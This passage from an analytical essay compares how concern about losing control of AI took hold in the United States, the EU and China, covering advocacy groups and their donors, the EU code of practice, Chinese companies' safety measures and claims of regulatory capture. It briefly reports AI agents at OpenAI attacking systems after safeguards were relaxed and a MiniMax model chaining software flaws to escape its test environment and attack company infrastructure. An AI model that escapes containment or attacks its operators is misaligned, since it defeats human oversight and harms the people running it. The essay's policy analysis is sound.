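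The incident is weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, the agents were seeking answers rather than lasting power, and people stopped them. An article from the University of Sydney calls it "a gross failure of security governance" and argues that talk of a rogue agent shifts blame from the company to the technology. The warnings of an intelligence explosion that followed in September were mostly forecasts, but they bear on a condition that Narayanan (2026) had set in July. *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Anthropic's figures on automated research suggest that this condition deserves close watching, though they do not show that the pattern has broken.

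### Is early preparation cheap?

Advocates of early action reply that preparation costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. As the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before precautions make sense. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a reporting system would cut its probability by one in 10,000. The system would then be worth up to $100 million:

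$1,000,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = $100,000,000

Narayanan and Kapoor object that experts can only guess at the probability of extinction from AI. This hardly matters for a measure that imposes very little burden, because it is worthwhile on almost any guess. Whether a burdensome measure is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whose guess a government adopts.

Restrictions on who may build or use AI have serious drawbacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of the encryption software that later made online banking possible. They estimate that restricting AI models would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best ones. More recently, according to Platformer, Hugging Face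 had to use Chinese models to defend itself against the attack, because the Trump administration had made the developers of the leading American models limit their cybersecurity abilities.

Laws are also hard to undo. Klonick compares a hasty AI law to the rules behind cookie notices on websites, which remain in force although few people think they work. A measure that costs little money can still occupy specialists who are in short supply, so the complaint about diverted attention still applies.

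### Measures that both camps support

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with some of their main opponents, who had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Their essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, backs compulsory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. The two groups also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Klonick's list overlaps with theirs and adds liability for harm to third parties. As Klonick points out, anyone who believes that companies cut corners can support such rules without believing that models are about to go rogue.

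How well these measures address present harms depends on what they require. California's law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but a hiring tool that rejects qualified women would not count as one. An auditor who checks whether an agent can escape its test environment will not find that bias either. Legislators could widen the reporting and auditing duties to cover such harms, at some extra cost.

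Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and protection for researchers. People worried about extinction and people focused on present harms already agreed on those measures, so their dispute was probably not the main obstacle to action.

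## Do groups outside government and industry set the agenda?

Disclosure rules and audits can have support from all sides and still make no progress unless someone keeps pressing officials for them. In the United States, nonprofits with staff, donors and lobbyists do much of that work, while in China hardly anyone can do it openly. This suggests that public debate about losing control of AI grows where independent groups can organise, which would be a simple explanation for why the fear became a public debate in America but stayed mostly among experts in China.

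The claim that outside groups set the agenda covers three effects. A group might get officials to notice the danger, supply the wording of a law or standard, or keep the subject under discussion while nobody in power wants to act on it. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### What the law allows

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Private foundations give tens of millions of dollars | Foundations give less, and public money matters more | The state and companies pay for most of it |
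| Draft bills | Groups write bills together with legislators | Groups lobby, but the Commission proposes nearly all laws | Scholars publish drafts with no official status |
| Testify | Committees invite groups to public hearings | Groups join hearings and written consultations | Officials consult chosen experts, often in private |
| Sue | Groups can sue if they show harm, or file briefs in other cases | Approved consumer bodies can sue over breaches of the AI Act | Only prosecutors and certain approved bodies can sue on the public's behalf |
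| Campaign and protest | Legal, including election advertising | Legal, though election rules vary by country | Protests need police permission, and the Party allows no independent political campaigns |

A Chinese association generally needs a government sponsor before it can register. Under a separate law, in force since 2017, foreign nonprofits must either register with the police through a Chinese sponsor or find a Chinese partner and file each temporary activity. Chinese people and organisations may not take money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither. The law also bars foreign nonprofits from funding political activity, so an American foundation cannot pay for a campaign in Beijing as it can in Washington.

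Some Americans are suspicious of foreign money too. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, blames opposition to American AI partly on Chinese state media and foreign billionaires. But American groups can open an office without a government sponsor.

### The American groups and their donors

The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and specialises in open letters, advertising and lobbying. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes that Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, co-created Skype and invested early in DeepMind. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute its largest gift, in tokens then valued at about $665 million.

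The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy. Its lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 with Encode, a group Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while still at school. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help write and promote it. Encode also filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on alignment theory for about two decades before it turned to persuading the public and policymakers. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests outside AI companies' offices.

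Much of the money in this field comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funds. The foundation has funded the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the foundation has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

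Oddly, the safety groups rely on donors whose wealth depends partly on the success of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The foundation's head expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, worries that AI companies could instead lose 80% of their value, and that the safety groups' donors would then lose much of their wealth.

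The donors' choice of groups is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their investments, though. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, but the institute he co-founded wants to prohibit what Anthropic is trying to build. The donors also don't fund everyone who shares their fears. Holly Elmore, who has led PauseAI's American branch, complains that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they want to keep their influence inside the companies.

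### Did donors buy influence in Washington?

The best-known accusation came in October 2023, when Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Critics quoted by Fortune (2023) feared that the network would divert Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies.

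Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows could write laws that mattered to their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports Horizon's reply that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views. Supporters add that Congress has too few people who understand AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies also paid for congressional AI fellows, through a scientific association.

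Horizon's reply is reasonable, but a funder can influence policy without instructing anyone. It can choose a subject, and people who already care about that subject will apply. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, counts it as a success that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, but a critic would cite the same fact as evidence of lasting influence.

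Congress has since passed neither a law on catastrophic risk nor the nearer-term rules that the fellows were supposedly crowding out. There is better evidence of influence on the White House. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting rules for powerful models, which contained a clause on AI that evades human control. If the report is right, donors' money helped to put loss of control into federal policy. A new president revoked the order fifteen months after Biden signed it.

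### Getting officials to notice

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement is the clearest case of an outside group bringing the subject to a leader's attention, since Ursula von der Leyen read it to the European Parliament within four months. But ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement, and the signatories who impressed politicians were scientists and company heads. The center's contribution was to collect their signatures on a one-sentence statement.

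China shows that a concern can reach officials without freely organised groups. Gao Wen and his colleagues described uncontrollable AGI in a state academy's journal in 2021. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) points to a technical document from February 2024 in which TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, told AI providers to watch for deception, self-replication and self-modification. TC260 issued the document seven months before its first framework, and there had been no marches or petitions for it.

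Later contacts were just as private or specialised. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned publicly that July about losing control of self-improving AI. Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials the same week.

The counterexample is imperfect. Chinese experts had read the foreign statements and some had signed them, so a campaign abroad might have helped set the agenda in China. But Gao's paper came before those campaigns, so at least some Chinese scientists recognized the danger without them. A government can evidently learn about it from its own advisers.

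### The Statement on Superintelligence

These groups have a stronger claim to have shaped the wording of proposals. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar later turned that call into a bill. Under the statement, the ban would be lifted only if there were broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

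The signatories differed widely in politics and profession. They included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; the evangelical leader Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Future of Life Institute also listed Andrew Yao and Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

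An accompanying poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim counts everyone who did not choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure.

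Legislators made the advocacy group's proposal stricter in the Sanders–Casar bill. The group's statement concerned only AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the bill sets a lower threshold. The bill's ban is also permanent, whereas Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, had insisted that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

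Encode's work in California produced more law. After Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Encode co-sponsored SB 53, a weaker bill that mentions loss of control, and Newsom signed it.

### Who won in the EU's code of practice?

Outside groups had a formal role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. According to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, by the American think tank CSIS, industry made up only about 20% of participants.

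| | What they wanted | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists and "long-termists" | Strong safety duties for frontier models; compulsory outside evaluation | More demanding tests, but outside evaluators only in limited cases | Loss of control on the compulsory list; outside evaluators in most cases |
| Consumer and human rights groups | Privacy and fundamental rights | More documentation of personal data, abusive images and the workers who label data | Discrimination left off the compulsory list |
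| Copyright holders | Disclosure of copyrighted training material | Companies to document how they acquired rights to data | A separate copyright chapter, which many rightsholders called inadequate |

The long-termists did best, but it's hard to say how much of that was their doing, because loss of control was already in the AI Act's recitals and in several companies' own safety policies. CSIS notes that Dario Amodei shared their position on outside evaluation. The human rights groups lost on their main point even though they had allies among the legislators who had negotiated the Act.

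The number of participants mattered less than it seems to. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code and did not need the participants' agreement. Companies that make general-purpose models had their own workshops with these experts, while most other participants met the experts in four large plenary sessions. The AI Act lets the Commission invite companies to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society may "support the process". CSIS worried that companies would refuse to sign a code written against them, and the option to refuse gave companies an influence that no campaigner had.

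The EU is further evidence that freedom to organise is not enough for outside groups to set the agenda. European groups can lobby, protest and go to court, but loss of control has remained mainly a subject for officials and experts. Lack of money may be part of the reason. The European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* reports just over €5 million in new funding from 17 foundations for work on AI and society in general. That is less than a sixth of the single grant that supports Redwood Research.

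### Concordia AI in Beijing

Concordia AI shows how much an independent organisation can do in China, and by what means. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker who advised OpenAI on the release of its early language models. Tse calls Concordia an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. China has no national legal category for social enterprises, and many register as companies, which do not need a government sponsor.

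Tse says Concordia advises government bodies and sits on national standards committees, helps AI laboratories write safety frameworks, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The frameworks include the Shanghai AI Laboratory's system of yellow and red lines. At Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, appeared with Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan.

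Concordia AI's annual *State of AI Safety in China* is one of the main English-language guides to the subject. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tests models from 15 developers in China and abroad for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

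Publishing such results takes some courage. CAICT, the government think tank, also tests Chinese models and has found serious risks, but it mostly withholds the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia has also asked in its newsletter whether China can safely release its best models with open weights, a practice Chinese officials support.

Concordia AI's three kinds of work do not include petitions, protests, lawsuits or campaigns against a ministry. When Tse called for international red lines at the 2024 Seoul summit, the audience was governments and companies, according to Concordia AI. Tse's approach depends on officials and laboratories continuing to invite Concordia in. Concordia can tell a standards committee that a test is missing, but it would risk losing that access if it told the public that the committee had ignored its advice.

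Outsiders cannot easily trace Concordia AI's influence. Its *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou as chair of the national working group on AI safety standards, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency centre, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. All five work for state or state-backed institutions. Concordia may well suggest wording to such bodies, but the published standards do not show who proposed which sentence.

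### Keeping the subject alive

Organising by independent groups seems to matter most after the first burst of attention. In America, groups that were first concerned with human extinction have found allies with other worries. The Future of Life Institute helped to organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which supporters met in New Orleans to ratify. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists 33 principles, including labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives in some cases of serious harm.

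The organisations listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, alongside PauseAI. Pope Leo warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical in May 2026. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, a petition for the declaration, cites both the encyclical and a story about nurses replaced by AI.

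In the institute's own polling, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, making it the most popular principle. It is also vague enough to cover a worker's objection to an automated manager. Unions joined largely over jobs, and parents over chatbots that befriend children, so their support does not show that they fear rogue superintelligence. The institute gains access to government from this broader appeal. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. A warning about extinction would probably not have won it that role.

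Outside groups also pay for attention. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states. Curi reports that AI safety groups and donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, some of it to reassure candidates who feared the industry's political committees. Part of that money came from researchers at AI companies, so the industry and its critics overlap. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI.

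Opponents see outside groups' influence as manipulation. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traces groups that issue warnings to backers friendly with the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that more than 100 million people read. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that an effective altruist network had helped to stage it. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere, and the network could have spread his warning without inventing the concern behind it.

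Trump officials attacked effective altruism by name that month. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll from around then in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Few of them can have got that view directly from think tanks. The year's incidents and people's own use of AI could also explain it, and no study has separated their effects from those of the campaigns.

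Even if Chinese groups could campaign, they would find less public alarm to draw on. Tse cites a survey in which Chinese respondents accepted that AGI might pose an existential risk but thought people could largely control it. However, such surveys are few and small, and people hear fewer warnings where organising a campaign is not allowed.

Outside pressure can make a difference, as a comparison of China and California shows. Ng reports that a draft national standard published in May 2024 was based on TC260's February document but left out its long-term risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final standards of 2025 still dealt only with current harms. In California, Encode and its allies publicly backed another bill in response to Newsom's veto. No Chinese organisation could have campaigned like that to restore the missing risks to the standard, though TC260 continued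 to address them in its voluntary frameworks.

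## Does the search for revenue keep the concern out?

One explanation for China's quieter debate is the scarcity of campaigners. Another, common since 2023, is that Chinese developers were seeking paying customers rather than AGI, so few of their staff had reason to worry about losing control of it. Thompson recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that neither its government nor its laboratories were putting much money or computing power into building a machine smarter than human experts.

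In the United States, some of the companies with the fastest-growing sales also issue the loudest warnings about losing control of AI. This counts against the idea that the search for revenue keeps the concern out, which should hold in other countries too if it is right.

### How sales might crowd out the worry

Commercial work takes up attention. An engineer who spends the year making a shopping assistant cheaper seldom has reason to ask whether a model would resist being switched off. Compliance staff deal first with whichever rule could shut the product down, and investors ask about users, prices and margins. The search for revenue also affects which researchers find jobs and funding. Fu Jie, one of the few people then studying AI safety in China, told Sixth Tone in *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he spent less than 30% of his time on it, partly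 because he could not raise enough money, especially from industry. He was not sure the work would help his career.

Companies that keep quiet about safety problems may still care about them. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, pointed out in the same article that people in industry may fear that discussing safety problems will reveal their own models' capabilities.

If the hypothesis is right, companies that pursue AGI should warn more than companies that sell applications, warnings should fade as a company's sales grow, and a country whose industry concentrates on applications should have a small debate. China before 2026 fits the last prediction fairly well, but the other two match the evidence much less well.

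### AI+ and the rules that companies fear

Chinese policy rewards applications. In its "AI+" plan, the State Council (2025) told ministries and local governments to work AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wants AI agents and smart devices, such as AI phones and connected cars, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan does not define the rate, so officials could presumably meet much of the target by counting new phones. Its passage on security covers opaque models, invented facts and biased algorithms, but the plan does not mention AGI or loss of control.

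Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to strengthen a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every incident and every solved maths problem into a story about whether AGI is close. That would help to explain why China has a smaller debate about losing control of AI. But AI+ is industrial policy, and officials might push hospitals to adopt agents even if the suppliers lost money on them. State policy, rather than the search for revenue, may therefore explain the smaller debate.

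The compliance part of the mechanism has better support. China may not allow the public release of a chatbot that takes the wrong line on Taiwan, but it has no comparable rule for a model that deceives its evaluators. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* discusses a white paper from CAICT, a government think tank, that named online information and network security as top concerns for generative AI, partly because companies were still struggling to moderate content.

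Companies did make promises about more distant risks. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments to test their models for severe threats, be open about the models' limits and set up safety teams. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) interprets this as convergence with Western practice. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

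In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had tested its models for frontier risks and kept the results to itself. They link such secrecy to Beijing's own caution about the subject. DeepSeek's silence therefore does not necessarily mean it had lost interest. Counting public statements to measure concern would have missed those tests, which is a problem for much of the evidence behind the revenue hypothesis.

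### Chinese companies that want AGI

The claim that nobody in China was pursuing AGI was always doubtful. The government announced in 2017 that it intended to build broadly capable AI, and CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviewed scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 to see whether researchers were acting on that goal. Most of the papers covered routine applications, but enough covered possible precursors of AGI for CSET to call the ambition genuine.

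DeepSeek is the hardest case for the hypothesis. In May 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met privately with investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm it, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, and 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, reports searching for the original recording without success. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. I would not rely on any single phrase, but the gist matches what Liang has said in interviews since 2023.

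 Software transcribed the recording, so some of the names and numbers may be wrong.

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" towards AGI and that its products are by-products. At one point the company hardly wanted to maintain its consumer service, but people kept using it. Liang expects progress in steps. Models that reason at length arrived in 2025 and agents in 2026, and Liang expects the next step to be a model that keeps learning after training. The step after that is what Liang calls a singularity, when a model can do everything people can and develops its own next version.

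This is recursive self-improvement, which frightens many American researchers but which Liang treats as a milestone. The long summary by 李 and 温 contains no warning about losing control. So a company can aim at AGI, care little about sales and still say nothing alarming to its investors. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) shows that he was talking mainly about work.

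Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier on the question, told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other Chinese laboratories have discussed recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Zhipu, which wants its next model to train itself, has been publicly listed since January 2026. Chinese shareholders are evidently willing to hear about AGI. Chorzempa also suggests that the laboratories are not alarmed because they think they can rely on American work on alignment and security.

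### "Feel the risks"

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation in September 2026. He told reporters that American developers, because they have so much computing power, may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes his advice that Chinese companies "speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". Faster development would require equipment for which Huawei is China's main supplier.

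The observation may still be right. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian saying that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things". Liang put the gap between the largest American and Chinese models at about a factor of ten, with the American ones using some 800 billion parameters at a time and the Chinese ones using tens of billions.

If Xu is right, concern should grow as Chinese models improve, regardless of sales. That is roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis in which only about 31 of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer. Several large Chinese companies then did more within a few weeks.

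| Company | Measure in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model, including outside tests for frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | Paid for an outside assessment of V4 Pro and published a policy on systemic risk |
| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed |
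| MiniMax | Withheld some abilities of its M4 model from the general release |

DeepSeek's assessment is the most relevant to loss of control because it examined whether the model could escape human control. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Tencent, which makes its money from games, messaging and advertising, was the first major Chinese AI company to publish outside tests of frontier risks. If the search for revenue kept the concern out, Tencent would have been among the last to do so.

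According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax found that M4 could combine software flaws to escape a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. This is close to what Xu had in mind.

The measures in the table may have causes other than better models. Chinese officials had just announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, and foreign customers may want to see a safety report before they buy. Most of the measures address hacking and misuse more than loss of control. But they came from companies that were competing hard for customers, so the search for revenue did not prevent them.

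### The American exception

Anthropic's sales ran at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and $14 billion by February 2026. Amodei's warnings became more urgent over the same period, and by November he wanted a legal limit on the pace of development.

Sam Altman's case is less clear. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and in 2026 he came to support pacing. OpenAI's sales grew throughout the later part of this period, so they cannot explain why he changed direction twice. The timing of his changes better matches the arrival of a president hostile to regulation and then the July break-ins.

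A company's stance on AI risk seems to depend more on what it sells than on how much. Nvidia makes far larger profits than the developers that buy its chips, and its head, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that AI safety needs no new laws. If the AI race slowed, Nvidia would lose orders from all the developers in it. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, Huang also claimed that nobody in China talks about AI doom. However, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao has spoken publicly about the risk.

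### Regulatory capture

David Sacks explains the American exception by saying that the warnings are good for business. In October 2025, nearly a year before he attacked Amodei's call for pacing, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The idea of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because they sold more illegal liquor. Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in 2023 and cast some company heads as the bootleggers. But the Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere, and one company can employ both sincere believers and people who want to profit from regulation.

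A rule with a fixed cost shows how capture might work. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year:

- a company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of it;
- a company with $500 million pays 2%;
- a company with $100 million pays 10%.

The large company might welcome such a rule even if it thought the danger was imaginary. Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which is lighter on smaller companies, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. That answers the charge well for SB 53, because the companies in the last line of the example would escape most of the cost and the law binds Anthropic itself.

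The charge applies more strongly to pacing, because a limit on how fast everyone improves tends to preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic is at or near the top. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Amodei also wants, would hold back Chinese competitors. But a leader that expects to pull further ahead gives something up by accepting a limit, and Amodei's plan would let officials block work inside Anthropic as well. Whether the plan helps or hurts the company depends on how quickly it would have advanced without the limit, which outsiders cannot observe.

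### Where the money goes

Lobbying records are a poor guide to what companies believe, because a company reports how much it spent and which subjects it raised, but not whether it wanted a bill strengthened or weakened. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million, while Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, spent about $26 million.

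Election spending is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light federal standard in place of state laws, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to put $65 million into state races through its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

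Most of the industry's money went to candidates who would regulate less, which counts against the claim that AI companies as a whole are frightening the public in order to get regulated. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage over the companies on the other side. Brockman's donations also show that an executive can pay to defeat a sponsor of safety laws while his company's head calls for restraint.

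### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) observes that its prospectus warns investors about "existential" dangers. American companies must disclose material risks and can face lawsuits for leaving one out, so they tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic believes in these dangers.

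Anthropic's structure is better evidence of what its founders want to be able to do. According to Fortune's account of the filing, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Ordinary shareholders could not force it to release a model that the board considered unsafe.

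They could not force Anthropic to be careful either. The arrangement protects the founders' judgement, whether good or bad. The company will still need to raise money from investors who can sell their shares if a delay hurts sales.

### Mistral and its customers

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, seems to fit the revenue hypothesis better. It sells models and services to businesses, and its head, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God" and that he believed in neither AGI nor God. Germany's Aleph Alpha, which joined Mistral in opposing the AI Act's rules for foundation models in 2023, has since stopped competing to build the largest models and now helps companies and public bodies use AI.

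In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to pause the Act for two years. The companies included Mistral, Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and the chipmaking-equipment manufacturer ASML. The executives complained of unclear and overlapping rules and wanted to postpone both the rules on high-risk uses and the duties on general-purpose models, including the one on loss of control. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses.

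The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. One likely reason is that they fall on a handful of developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect any bank or manufacturer that uses AI in a sensitive way. A retailer such as Carrefour has little to gain from contesting OpenAI's duty to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Mistral had more at stake and still signed the code of practice within days of its publication. Commercial pressure in Europe weakened the rules on present harms more than those on loss of control, though it gave companies few reasons to discuss loss of control in public.

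### Telling conviction from self-interest

Commercial pressure seems to discourage a company from voicing the concern when it is following others, expects to copy their solutions, and faces heavier penalties for other faults. Most Chinese developers were in that position until 2026, and Mistral partly still is. Commercial pressure can strengthen the concern when a company's own models start to misbehave, when customers will pay for reliability, or when a rule would burden competitors more. All three conditions can apply to Anthropic at once, so it is hard to infer its motives from its revenue.

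A warning is more informative when the company gives something up to act on it. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data, and The Next Web reported that this lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Even these acts have some value as advertising. It would be more telling if Anthropic still wanted a limit on capabilities after losing its lead, or if it backed strict liability for harm, which would cost the company money without keeping competitors out.

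Private documents would help most, because executives have less reason to perform in them. A lawsuit by Elon Musk made some of OpenAI's early emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. OpenAI did not yet exist and had no revenue to protect, so the worry looks real, but Altman was already using it as a reason to build the technology. For Chinese companies, the nearest equivalent is the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting.

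## Do incidents and everyday use make it a public issue?

Most people learn about AI from the news and from using it, and either could turn loss of control from a specialists' worry into a public issue. A visible incident might do this by forcing officials to respond, while everyday use might do it more slowly by showing hundreds of millions of people what AI systems can do and how they go wrong.

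### July to September 2026

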